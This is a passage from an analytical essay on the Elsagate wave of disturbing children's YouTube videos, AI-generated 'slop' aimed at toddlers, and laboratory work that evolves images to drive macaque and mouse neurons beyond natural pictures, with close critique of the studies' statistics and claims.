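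The argument that YouTube was responsible doesn't require children to prefer disturbing videos. If one child in a thousand met the dentist cartoon by accident, YouTube would still have had a duty to act. It is harder to tell how much harm the videos did. *New Dark Age* asserts that children are being traumatized and mentions parents who noticed changes in behaviour, but parents' reports can't show how common such effects are or how long they last. Ada Derana includes one from the mother of an autistic four-year-old. She said that two months after she stopped his access to YouTube, he was still repeating the videos' screams and crying to have it back. He may have missed these videos in particular, or just YouTube.

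Bridle's claim that no controls are possible without collapsing the system was too strong. YouTube removed many videos and cut off the income of others without collapsing. Bridle also suggests in the chapter that the internet amplifies hidden desires, and that here the result is violent. But Bridle hopes the violence doesn't come from the children, so it's unclear whose desires the videos reflect. Finding out would require knowing how many disturbing videos there were and how children responded to them.

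### Labelling 4,797 videos

The most thorough attempt to count the Elsagate videos is *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, by Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019). They took search phrases and channel names from r/ElsaGate, and more search phrases from another Reddit forum that lists full-length cartoons. They also collected random videos and the most popular videos in five countries. They then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each starting video for up to three steps, which brought the total to more than 844,000 videos.

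Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then labeled each of about 5,000 sampled videos. They labeled a video "suitable" if it was for children aged 1 to 5 and had nothing objectionable in it, and "disturbing" if it targeted the same children but contained, for example, sexual hints, frightening scenes or screams. "Restricted" videos were for adults, and "irrelevant" ones were acceptable but not for toddlers. The team used the majority's label and dropped the 4% of videos on which all three disagreed, which left 4,797.

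| How the team found the videos | Suitable | Disturbing | Restricted | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsagate phrases and channels | 805 | 857 | 324 | 394 |
| Other children's phrases | 650 | 47 | 21 | 243 |
| Random selection | 27 | 5 | 67 | 867 |
| Most popular | 31 | 20 | 7 | 432 |

The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The definition of "disturbing" is also broad, since it includes any video for toddlers that would be rated PG or higher in American cinemas, and *Frozen* itself is rated PG. However, the team accepted a cat hitting a mouse in *Tom and Jerry* as suitable.

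Papadamou and colleagues used the labels to train a *classifier*, software that sorts items into categories. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, view and like counts, and details such as length, but not the footage itself. With four categories, it was right 64% of the time. The team therefore merged suitable and irrelevant videos into "appropriate", and disturbing and restricted ones into "inappropriate", which raised accuracy to 84.3%. Calling every video appropriate would have been right 71.9% of the time.

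They then ran the classifier on the whole collection. It flagged 1.05% of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos and 0.45% of the 154,957 other children's videos as inappropriate. A video counted as "Elsagate-related" if it was within three recommendations of an Elsagate search or channel, so most of these videos probably had nothing disturbing in them, and the 1.05% is not the share of Elsagate videos that were inappropriate.

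### Why 1% is a weak estimate

When software looks for something rare, even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real cases. Let *p* be the true share of inappropriate videos, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of appropriate videos that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With 1.05% of videos flagged, very different values of *p* are possible:

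| Inappropriate videos caught (*s*) | Appropriate videos wrongly flagged (*f*) | True share of inappropriate videos (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.5% |

The classifier's 84.3% accuracy on the labelled videos can't show which row is right. It mislabelled about one in six of those videos. If it had wrongly flagged appropriate videos at anything like that rate in the large collection, it would have flagged far more than 1% of them. It must have behaved differently there, perhaps because the share of inappropriate videos was far lower than the 28% in the labelled set.

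Papadamou and colleagues checked some of the classifier's decisions by hand in a related experiment, which simulated a toddler clicking at random. The results suggest that the classifier missed many more disturbing videos than it wrongly flagged. They looked at all 338 videos it had flagged and found 84.6% of them disturbing, or about 286. They also looked at 300 of the 176,619 it had passed as appropriate and found 1.6% of those disturbing. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times as many as it caught.

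The estimate of 2,800 rests on about five videos in a sample of 300, so the true number could easily be a third of that or more than double. It still suggests that the flagged share was several times too low, at least in the simulation. Judges also labeled 47 of the 961 videos from ordinary children's searches, about 5%, as disturbing, which supports the same conclusion. However, a search may turn up a higher share of disturbing videos than the recommendations that follow it.

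### How likely is "likely"?

In the simulation, the researchers typed in a search phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random, and then clicked on random recommendations until they had taken ten steps. They repeated this random walk 100 times for each phrase. At least one flagged video appeared in 3.5% of the walks that started from Elsagate phrases with the inappropriate words removed, compared with 1.3% of those that started from other children's phrases.

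The abstract states that young children are "not only able, but *likely*" to come across disturbing videos when they browse at random from harmless ones. Most people would not call a 3.5% chance (about 1 in 29) likely, and that figure comes from phrases that began as Elsagate searches. For ordinary children's phrases, the chance is about 1 in 77. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021), repeats the word "likely".

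One defense of this claim is that children watch often. If a child took such a walk every day and each carried an independent 3.5% risk, the chance of at least one flagged video within a month would be about 66%. The other defense is that the classifier missed many disturbing videos. If about 1.8% of the videos in the simulation were disturbing, as the hand checks imply, and they were spread evenly, about 16% of ten-video walks would include one. The hand-checked sample was tiny, so anything from 7% to 34% is plausible. The 16% figure is much more worrying than 3.5%, but it still doesn't make an encounter "likely" in a single session, and it includes walks that started from explicit Elsagate phrases.

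Flagged videos were also most common at the first step of the walks and became less common after that, which conflicts with the popular picture of a recommender that leads children deeper into disturbing material. In the Elsagate-related collection, about 3% of the recommendations from flagged videos led to other flagged videos, compared with 0.6% of those from unflagged videos. Flagged videos did cluster, then, but most recommendations from them led to unflagged videos. A real child, unlike the simulation, might choose the strangest thumbnail every time and get a different result.

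### The disturbing videos had fewer views

Papadamou and colleagues found that suitable videos in the Elsagate-related group had substantially more views than disturbing ones. The opposite should have happened if the loop had led to disturbing videos because children most wanted to see them. The 805 suitable and 857 disturbing videos are similar in subject, and many in both sets feature the same characters. The pattern didn't hold in the other groups, but those contain only 47, 5 and 20 disturbing videos.

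The team may have missed the most popular disturbing videos. It collected its sample of popular videos in November 2018, and if it gathered the Elsagate videos at around the same time, some of the biggest channels were already gone because of the 2017 removals. YouTube may also have shown the surviving videos to fewer people. But Tubefilter had seen a similar pattern nine months before the removals. A few of the superhero videos with faeces or sexual situations had more than a million views, but most had only tens of thousands, while the Webs & Tiaras channel as a whole was getting 100 million a week.

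Disturbing videos could still become popular. In the sample of popular videos, judges considered 51 to be aimed at toddlers and labelled 20 of those disturbing. Cluley's *YouTube isn't for kids* relays a Wired report about a cartoon in which an escalator traps and injures a woman with Minnie Mouse's head while her children cry. The cartoon drew more than three million views in a single day.

The evidence fits the idea that children prefer mild transgression better than the idea that they prefer horror. Webs & Tiaras included injections and poisonous gumballs, but it was mostly slapstick. A preference for mild transgression would resemble the gull chicks' response to Ross-Smith's rods, which was strongest at a moderate thickness. But view counts also depend on how often YouTube shows a video, and nobody has measured how children respond when only the amount of transgression changes.

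### Child, recommender or parent

For a small child to watch an Elsagate video, YouTube has to offer it, a parent has to choose it or fail to stop it, and the child has to keep watching. A producer can exploit any of these steps. The video would be a superstimulus only if it exploited the child's attention, but gaming the recommender or deceiving the parent is still reward hacking.

The case that these videos exploited children's attention rests mainly on their subject matter and on what producers noticed. The videos show injections, toilets, pregnancy and frightening villains, which small children wonder or worry about. The characters are familiar too. The Verge Today quotes the view that even two- and three-year-olds see them every day on nappies and in shops. Phil Ranta, whose company represented Webs & Tiaras, said there that very young children like to watch one thing over and over,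 and that the same child had probably seen some of the videos 50 times. He told Tubefilter that the lack of speech helped the skits reach viewers abroad. It may also have suited toddlers, who lose interest in a video when they can't understand the words.

But none of this isolates the effect of the disturbing content. A harmless skit has the same costumes, music and lack of speech, and a child who asks for a video 50 times may like any of these features. The philosopher John Holbo wasn't surprised that children enjoy violent, gross-out stories about toys. In *What Am I Seeing?* (2017), he imagines a child whose toy Hulk is a doctor and gives another toy an injection, which would just be funny. He was alarmed that software spread such scenes so widely. If he is right about how children play, an injection scene may hold a child's attention because it resembles an ordinary game, without triggering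 an unusually strong response.

There is better evidence that producers exploited search and recommendation. The disturbing videos in the Elsagate-related group carried the same tags as the suitable ones. The Week's *Does ‘Elsagate’ prove YouTube is too big to control?* explains that YouTube Kids suggested videos based on shared keywords or similar audiences, and that nobody screened the suggestions beforehand. A disturbing video with the right tags could therefore appear next to a real cartoon. Toy Monster said it got most of its views from suggested videos rather than subscribers.

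That last fact is less conclusive than it looks. YouTube's published design ranked videos by expected watch time, so a video that children turned off at once should soon have dropped in the ranking. Tags can get a video shown at first, but a channel that gets its views from suggestions for a year probably also holds its viewers' attention. Most of the nastier videos never had that sustained success, and for them shared tags may be most of the explanation.

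The videos exploited parents' trust in brands, including YouTube's own. The A.V. Club's *Take a trip to the automated hellscape of YouTube videos aimed at* notes that YouTube marketed the Kids app as a filtered service, full of videos "that are just right for kids". A parent who searched for Peppa Pig's visit to the dentist could find the torture version on the first page of results. Some uploaders filed disturbing videos under "Education" or "Music", and the escalator cartoon played even in YouTube's restricted mode. In the simulation, 2.9% of walks that began with a *Peppa Pig* search included a flagged video, and in most of these it appeared at the first step, as one would expect if imitations sat close to the real episodes.

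Some producers didn't hide the disturbing content, though. Image-recognition software found violence in the thumbnails of some Elsagate-related videos, and 60% of those videos were disturbing, compared with 36% of all Elsagate-related videos. A violent thumbnail would put off most parents, so those producers were presumably trying to attract the children themselves.

### Fake views, pranks and the grooming claim

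Many of the views may also have been fake, or the producers may have wanted something other than children's attention. People grew more suspicious of bots because channels had switched off likes and dislikes and the comments were gibberish. Eric denied using bots, and Toy Monster attributed the gibberish to children banging on keyboards. A producer accused of fraud would deny it, guilty or not, but nobody seems to have found evidence against them.

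Papadamou and colleagues also suspected manipulation because disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes to dislikes than suitable ones, which they read as an attempt to improve the videos' ranking. The likes could also have come from teenagers who enjoyed the videos as dark jokes. Toddlers rarely click "like" on purpose, so the likes are weak evidence about them.

Some producers were probably joking. According to Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos that look like they're for*, many strange videos of children's characters belong to a genre called YouTube Poop, whose makers cut up real shows to amuse other fans, mock children's entertainment and expose weaknesses in YouTube. This can explain why somebody made a cruel *Peppa Pig* parody, but not why children saw it, since they still had to reach it through a recommendation or a search.

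The most serious accusation is that the videos prepared children for sexual abuse. It was common on Reddit, where some users believed that the order of colours in the videos was a code. One user told The Verge that they suspected mind control but had no evidence. *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* (Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila, 2019) also makes the accusation, stating that the videos accustom children to sexual content so that paedophiles can groom them more easily. It then concedes that there is no reliable evidence for this, or about who made the videos and why. The sources it cites for this passage support the concession, and its experiments do not test the claim.

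Those experiments tested whether software could detect Elsagate videos. Ishikawa and colleagues trained it on the frames and motion of 1,118 Elsagate videos and 1,567 harmless ones, and the version they chose was 92.6% accurate on 609 videos collected seven months later. Another version's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 62.0% on those later videos. The high score is also open to doubt. The Elsagate examples came from channels that Reddit users had reported, while the harmless ones came from official channels such as Disney's, so the software may partly have learned to tell cheap animation from expensive animation. Ishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users counted even some nursery rhymes and colour lessons as Elsagate.

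In the documented cases of sexual predators using YouTube in 2017, adults watched and commented on videos of real children. Those cases were a good reason for YouTube to turn off comments, but they aren't evidence that the makers of Spider-Man skits were working with predators. Advertising money was an obvious motive for the known makers.

### The records that could decide

Different explanations may apply to different videos, or all of them to the same one. View counts can't distinguish between them, but YouTube has other records that could. The most informative would be *retention*, the share of viewers still watching at each moment of a video, broken down by the viewer's age. A researcher could compare the retention of each disturbing video with that of a mild one that has the same characters, length and upload date.

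| Main explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The disturbing parts hold children's attention | Children stay with the disturbing video for longer than with its match, and replay the disturbing scenes |
| Tags and titles fool the recommender | Many showings beside popular cartoons, but ordinary or poor retention |
| Brands fool parents | Many views from searches for the brand, and a sharp drop when the disturbing part begins |
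| Bots inflate the count | Many views from accounts or devices that behave unlike people, and few in YouTube Kids |

The same retention curve could have opposite meanings depending on the viewers' ages. If ten-year-olds stayed for the injection scene and two-year-olds left, the videos would be crude comedy for schoolchildren that sometimes reached toddlers by mistake. On the main site, YouTube often can't tell how old viewers are, since small children watch on a parent's account. The Kids app is a better source of data on young viewers. When reporters found conspiracy theories there in 2018, YouTube replied that those videos had averaged just over 100 views in the app, according to Fortune (2018), so the company can count each video's views in the app separately.

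Even retention is an imperfect measure of whether children wanted to watch, because a frightened child may stare at the screen and a toddler alone with a tablet may not know how to leave. It would help to know whether children later returned to the same video by tapping on it, excluding views started by autoplay. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but showing torture scenes to two-year-olds would be unethical.

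## AI-generated videos for young children

The Elsagate producers of 2017 needed people to animate or act. By late 2025, one person could make a song video for toddlers in minutes, Bloomberg reported in *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025). "Slop" is the popular name for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Cheaper production lets producers try far more videos for each success, and it could eventually let software take over the producers' part of the loop.

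### From a prompt to a finished video

Bloomberg's example is a tutorial by Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers. She asked ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" song lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la" and "clap clap", then pasted them into a video generator, which produced an animated reel of smiling children, animals and shapes dancing among butterflies and balloons.

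Less than two years earlier, making these videos took more steps. In *Monetizing Generative AI*, Niu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 377 tutorials that 47 YouTube channels published in early 2024. In one, Google's chatbot Bard writes a children's story, the image generator Leonardo.AI draws the pictures, and the producer joins them into a Disney-style video. Other tutorials add a synthetic voice, or use ChatGPT to find keywords that will help a video appear in searches. Passionfruit's *Cocomelon Ripoffs Are Targeting Kids* cites a March 2024 Wired report on similar tutorials, which recommended the speech generators ElevenLabs and Murf AI. Producers can also automate uploads, because YouTube accepts videos sent by other software.

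Some producers still do part of the work themselves. Garilao, a 21-year-old student in the Philippines, told NPR (2025) that he thinks up the stories for his clips about a kitten and its father, and spends one or two hours on each clip. Others hardly vary their clips. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, describe hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing the same "motorbike dance", all made from one AI template. Some accounts post dozens a day.

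In a newer method, a language model writes a program that draws every frame of the video, without using a video generator. Zou and Xu (2026) report in *After One-Click Video* that Zou's team, which makes science videos, used to take five days to make a five-minute video. With this method, in autumn 2026, the team could make three to five a day with Zou checking each one, or about twenty a day if the only check was that they looked good.

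### More attempts for each success

When videos become cheaper to make, producers can profit from videos that are less likely to become hits. Suppose a video costs *c* to make and has a probability *q* of becoming a hit that earns *R*. If other videos earn nothing, the producer makes money on average when *qR* > *c*. If *c* falls by a factor of 100, as it roughly did for Zou's unchecked videos, a producer can make money with a hit rate 100 times lower.

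Suppose one video in 1,000 becomes a hit. A team that takes five days to make each video produces six a month, so its chance of at least one hit that month is 1 − 0.999⁶, or 0.6%. If the team makes twenty a day, or 600 a month, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%, even if it learns nothing about children.

Some tutorials recommend this kind of blind optimization. At Brookings' July 2026 webinar *Behind the Screen*, Jenny Radesky, the pediatrician who led the thumbnail study, summed up their advice as "Just make them at scale and something will trend". Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said at the same event that some AI channels release thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might release a few.

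Mintz and Bozzi (2025), in *Slop for Kids*, searched YouTube for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned AI and children. They found 676 likely tutorials in English and 585 in Portuguese and, after much stricter filtering, 194 AI-generated children's videos in English and 34 in Portuguese. Most of the children's videos set AI visuals to nursery rhymes or lullabies. The search would have missed producers who don't mention AI, so the study can't show how many such videos exist.

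The median AI-generated children's video had only about 2,500 views, even after Mintz and Bozzi dropped the least-watched ones, but one Portuguese nursery rhyme had 39 million. We would expect this pattern if producers made many cheap attempts and a few succeeded. The successful video looked very different from the others on its channel, so its AI visuals may have helped. But another video on the channel had even more views, so the channel's producers either already knew how to reach a large audience or later did so by other means.

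The incomes that tutorials advertise are poor evidence of how often this works. Passionfruit mentions promises of $7,300 a month, and according to Gizmodo, Hinton claimed that people could make hundreds of dollars a day. People who publish tutorials profit from an audience of hopeful producers whether or not their viewers succeed. The 377 tutorials that Niu and colleagues studied had 22.4 million views in total. But some producers earn well. According to Michigan Public (2025), Garilao said he made $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expects after graduating.

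Making more videos doesn't automatically improve the search for engaging ones, because viewers have to test each one. According to Zou and Xu, platforms typically show a new video to a small trial audience, perhaps 100 people, and then to a larger one if it does better than similar videos. If viewers have time for *T* trial views a day and producers upload *N* new videos a day, each video gets *T*/*N* trial views. A hundredfold increase in uploads leaves each video with a hundredth of the trial audience, so few viewers that luck largely decides which videos advance.

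Zou and Xu simulated three rounds of testing, with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per video and 5% of uploads being good. They then increased the number of uploads without adding any good ones:

| Uploads compared with the start | Good videos among those that pass all three rounds |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 times | Nearly all |
| 10 times | About 12% |
| 100 times | About 0.1% |

Even when good videos multiplied as fast as the rest, they made up only about 10% of the winners at 100 times the uploads.

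Cheap production affects the claim about superstimuli in two opposite ways. Producers try more things, including some that nobody would have paid an animator to draw. But a video that would hold children's attention unusually well is less likely to be tested adequately. The simulation uses invented numbers and probably exaggerates the second effect, because it tests every video from scratch, while a real recommender can also learn from similar videos. This learning helps copies of a successful format more than a new format.

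### How many of these videos children see

In February 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. According to Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, the Times spent several weeks using a private browser to play videos from popular children's channels such as *CoComelon*, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel, then scrolling through the recommended YouTube Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. Reporters checked the videos by hand for labels and visual errors, and used AI-detection software because some fakes were too realistic to spot by eye.

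In one session, after *CoComelon*'s "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Lajka gives no percentage for the other sessions. One session is a small sample. If it included 50 videos, chance alone could move a share of 40% by about 14 percentage points either way. The session also used Shorts in a browser with no viewing history, so a child who uses the Kids app or a parent's account may see something different.

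The other widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, staff opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and scrolled through 500 Shorts. They classed 104 as AI-generated and 165 as "brainrot", which they define as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. The count applies to new users in general, not children specifically. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeated the exercise on TikTok and also counted the featured videos on children's hashtag pages.

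| Source | Videos counted | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Lajka, February 2026 | YouTube Shorts in one 15-minute session after a *CoComelon* video | Over 40% |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts on a new account | 21% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos on a new account | 59% |
| Kapwing, May 2026 | 2,000 TikTok videos under children's hashtags | 57% |

None of these figures measures how much of what children watch is AI-generated. Kapwing's subtitle refers to videos "served to new users and children", but the people who post videos choose the hashtags, so a hashtag page shows what producers are aiming at children. The children's category still had the highest share of the 20 that Kapwing checked, well ahead of science and education at 35%. For the tag #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were AI slop.

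People have dropped the qualifications when repeating these figures. At the Brookings webinar, Franz said that 40% of the recommendations after "popular preschool shows like Cocomelon" contained AI-generated content, which presents the result of one session as a general rate. Fortune (2026) credits Fairplay with finding that the top AI slop channels targeting children had earned over $4.25 million. That matches Kapwing's estimate of one year's income for a single Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, whose videos feature a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing doesn't describe it as a children's channel, and calculated the figure by applying an average advertising rate to the channel's views.

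Kapwing also concedes that it can't tell whether YouTube's software favours AI videos or producers just upload many of them. The thumbnail study had the same problem. Watch histories would better show what children see, and Radesky's laboratory already collects them by asking parents to copy the links of videos their toddlers have watched. One mother showed the Times her two-year-old's history, which included AI-generated Shorts. The girl had started with Ms. Rachel and the Wiggles and worked out how to scroll.

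### Extra limbs and old tricks

Many of these videos recombine formats that were already popular before AI. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a surprise egg rolls out of a barn amid rainbows and sparkles, and a horse with four legs and two arms hatches from it. Radesky pointed out other familiar features in the AI videos her team had collected, such as a giant duck beside a tiny cat, and an ice cream cone that turns into a baby animal before something explodes. Producers also add current events such as the Olympics to try to reach more feeds.

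The horse's arms are a new kind of variation. Human producers usually change a format on purpose, but the arms look like a mistake by the generator, which is closer to a random mutation. If an extra pair of arms made toddlers watch longer, the recommender could promote the video even though the producer never had the idea. The arms may equally make no difference, and the video may do well because children like the song. A producer who uploads several clips a day also has little time to discard any, so videos can survive regardless of quality.

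Syeda Jaria Hassan, who lives in Sargodha, Pakistan, taught children aged 4 to 8 at a Montessori school before she began making AI videos full-time with tools such as Runway and Google's Whisk. When the Times asked whether visual effects might distract children, she replied that television and other YouTube channels also rely on them heavily, and that she was following a long-established model. She also showed her videos to former pupils, who she says learned sounds, spellings and letters from them, according to the Times article *How A.I.-Generated Videos Are Distorting Your Child’s YouTube Feed*.

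Hassan is right that flashy effects are much older than AI. *Sesame Street* used music and slapstick too, but its researchers also tested what children understood. A few happy pupils are much weaker evidence, especially as Hassan doesn't seem to have compared them with children who hadn't seen the videos. But most children's television doesn't meet the *Sesame Street* standard either. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, argued at the Brookings event that what matters is whether somebody designed a video around children's development, not whether they used AI. On that view, a teacher who uses a video generator carefully might do better than a studio whose animators work without that care.

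### Are generation and recommendation one machine?

View counts could shape what a generator makes in three ways, which differ in how much people are involved. Some descriptions of AI slop suggest a single system that generates whatever children will watch.

People already choose prompts based on what gets views, and the tutorials teach them to do this. The AI-generated children's videos that Mintz and Bozzi found often closely resembled popular stories, songs and characters. The same kind of imitation produced the Finger Family videos, but each copy is now cheaper to make.

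Software could also generate many variants, upload them, read the view counts and keep the most viewed. Platforms already do this kind of selection when they try a video on a small audience or let producers compare two thumbnails. A program could replace the producer by using those results to write the next prompts, which current language models can easily do. A toddler channel could run this way today, but neither the Times nor Mintz and Bozzi describe one that does. Mintz and Bozzi do note that YouTube offers producers AI tools that suggest topics, draft scripts and create videos. If the suggestions reflect what is getting views, YouTube's software is influencing what producers make as well as what viewers see.

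Finally, a company could train the generator itself on engagement. Meta has done this with advertising text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes a language model called AdLlama. The team first trained a *reward model* on click data to predict how well a text would do. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. They also ran an A/B test, which compares versions by showing them to different groups. The work concerns short advertisements for adults, not videos or children.

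Training a video generator on children's viewing would be a much more powerful way to find superstimuli blindly than anything that tutorials recommend. Suppose one clip in 10,000 happens to contain something that holds toddlers' attention unusually well. Someone who selects among finished clips has to make about 10,000 to find one, then work out what was special about it before asking for more. Training can make the feature common in later clips, even if nobody notices what it is.

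Neither the Times review nor Mintz and Bozzi's study presents public evidence of such a generator. An ordinary producer would struggle to build one, because a channel has detailed records only for its own videos and generating video takes far more computing than generating a line of text. Google could build one more easily, because it owns YouTube and makes video generators. Franz said that Google also invests in AI channels for babies and toddlers. But this isn't evidence that Google has trained a generator on what children watch. US privacy law restricts Google's use of children's personal data, though it is less clear whether the law would prevent training on total watch times that identify no child.

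View counts probably already have a weaker influence on AI-generated videos. Kapwing points out that companies train video generators on existing footage. Popular formats have the most copies online, so the training data presumably includes many surprise egg videos, and a generator may readily produce one when someone asks for a toddler video. Past view counts would then affect its output even though nobody trained it to increase views.

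### The study behind the headlines

On 17 August 2026, Euronews published *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026), with a headline that attributed the claim to a study. The article's web address has "causes" instead of "could cause". The source was an essay, *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), which the Global Network on Extremism and Technology had published a week earlier. Pugnana and two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre for research on terrorism and security, had been monitoring TikTok.

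They describe AI-generated videos in which cute fruit and vegetables torture and kill one another. In some, a carrot attacks a potato with a saw or a hammer. Others imitate Islamic State propaganda. In one of these, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises that "the Carrot State will rise again". The videos combine brutal scenes with a friendly style, as the Elsagate cartoons did, and Pugnana thinks this may help them get past TikTok's moderators.

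This is evidence that the videos exist and that some of them borrow from extremists. The researchers didn't study any children or measure anyone's thinking or behaviour. They use "brain rot" to mean the supposed effects of fast, fragmented media. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* explains that the essay was not an experiment and had no cognitive tests or control group.

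The Next Web also defends the researchers by saying they write in the conditional throughout, which is too generous. They write that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate", but they assert without a "may" that such content "normalises specific extremist and violent narratives" and that slop pushes users towards increasingly extreme material. They would have had to follow the same users over time to show the second claim.

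Other coverage focused on radicalization. The STV News headline *AI clips of violent fruits and vegetables on TikTok ‘could radicalise children’* presented it as a possibility. *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, omitted the "could" and classed the videos as something that "directly leads to harm". The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated.

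The claims that these videos harm toddlers rest mainly on specialists' judgement. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that AI videos of animals diving into swimming pools take more effort for a child to understand because they give conflicting information about what is real. The experiment in which toddlers did slightly worse on an eye-movement task after watching fantastical cartoons gives her concern some indirect support. Her colleague McCall Booth suggested that children who get used to realistic but impossible scenes may later find it harder to recognize fakes, but the videos are too new for anyone to have checked this. A subheading in The Nightly's copy of the article refers to studies showing that under-fives can't understand short videos very well, but Lajka writes just below it that there aren't many studies yet.

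Factual mistakes are the easiest harm to investigate, because the producers promise a lesson and get it wrong, so researchers don't have to decide what a child's attention is for. LA School Report describes an AI-generated road-safety song in which cartoon children sing, "Red means stop, and green means right." Kapwing found a counting lesson in which the numbers didn't match the cookies. If Hassan's pupils did learn their letters from her videos, some children are probably learning the wrong traffic rule from the road-safety song. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning children to the faulty song or a corrected one and then asking them what a green light means.

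## Laboratory searches for stimuli stronger than natural ones

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a video generator on what children watch, but neuroscientists have built a similar loop in the laboratory. A computer generates pictures, an animal or a person looks at them, and the measured response determines which pictures the computer generates next. The researchers can then compare the pictures that evoke the strongest responses with natural pictures under the same conditions, a comparison that view counts don't provide.

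### Pictures bred by a monkey's neurons

A neuron in the visual part of the brain fires more for some pictures than for others. To find the picture that made a neuron fire most, researchers used to choose candidates by hand, much as Tinbergen did with gull chicks. But nobody can test every possible picture, since even a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ of them. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the neuron's firing to guide the search.

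They recorded from six macaques, in a region called the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces. The pictures came from a generative network, software that had learned from more than a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. One round of the search went like this:

1. The network draws 40 pictures, which in the first round look like random grey textures.
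2. The monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appears for a tenth of a second.
3. The computer counts how often the neuron fires between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and subtracts the background rate.
4. The ten lists of numbers with the highest scores go through to the next round unchanged.
5. The computer makes 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering the old ones, favouring those that made the neuron fire most.

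The search ran for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours. The neurons' response to the synthetic pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. Responses to the best synthetic picture and the best natural one differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those. In the other 21, the search found nothing clearly stronger than the natural pictures.

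This comparison slightly favors the synthetic pictures. A full search produces about 7,500 of them, while some experiments included only 108 natural ones, and the best of a larger set tends to score higher partly by luck. But luck can't explain the results on artificial neurons, which give the same response to a picture every time. When Ponce and colleagues ran the search on units in an image-recognition network, most of the evolved pictures drew stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. They also retested one real neuron two days after its search, showing each picture at least ten times, and pictures from late rounds still drew stronger responses than pictures from early ones.

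Among natural photographs, one neuron responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos. In searches on three different days, its winning picture was a brown shape with a smaller, pinkish patch on top that contained dark spots. For another neuron, the winning picture was repeatedly a black dot on a tan background. Like the gull chicks' striped rod, these pictures share something with the natural object without looking much like it. Ponce and colleagues suggest that some of them fall outside what the animal would normally encounter.

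In one of the few experiments where a natural picture drew a stronger response than the synthetic ones, it was a photograph of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a protective mask and gown. The difference was only 3.7% of the neuron's maximum firing rate. The response must depend partly on experience, since monkeys have no inborn reason to recognize laboratory gowns.

The search was blind, but it used a generative network that had already learned what photographs look like, so it never had to test meaningless patterns of pixels. Producers of children's videos have a similar advantage when they start from songs and characters that children already like.

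### Searching a model instead of an animal

Animals get tired, which limits how many pictures a search can test on them. Researchers can therefore train software to predict a neuron's responses, use it to search for the pictures with the highest predicted responses, and show the animal only those.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo searched for images that would activate V4, a middle stage of the visual system, more strongly than natural pictures do in three macaques. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, the natural pictures were 640 grey images of objects such as boats, faces and fruit on random backgrounds. The synthetic ones were patterns of pixels designed to raise the activity at a recording site as high as possible. The monkeys saw each picture at least 31 times, which removes much of the chance variation from the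 comparison. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that the measured responses in experiments of this kind matched the predictions.

Neuroscientists at Baylor College of Medicine used a similar method with mice that same year. On the first day, they showed each of five mice about 5,000 photographs while recording from more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a model on the responses and used it to design a picture for each of 150 neurons. They showed these pictures to the same mice over the following days.

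In one mouse, the team also searched 5,000 new photographs for the best natural alternative for each neuron, then cropped it and adjusted its contrast to match the synthetic picture. The synthetic picture drew a stronger response in 114 of the 150 neurons. The difference was statistically significant in 52 of these, while 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph. The best photographs closely resembled the synthetic pictures, so in this case the synthetic pictures were mostly purer versions of something common in nature.

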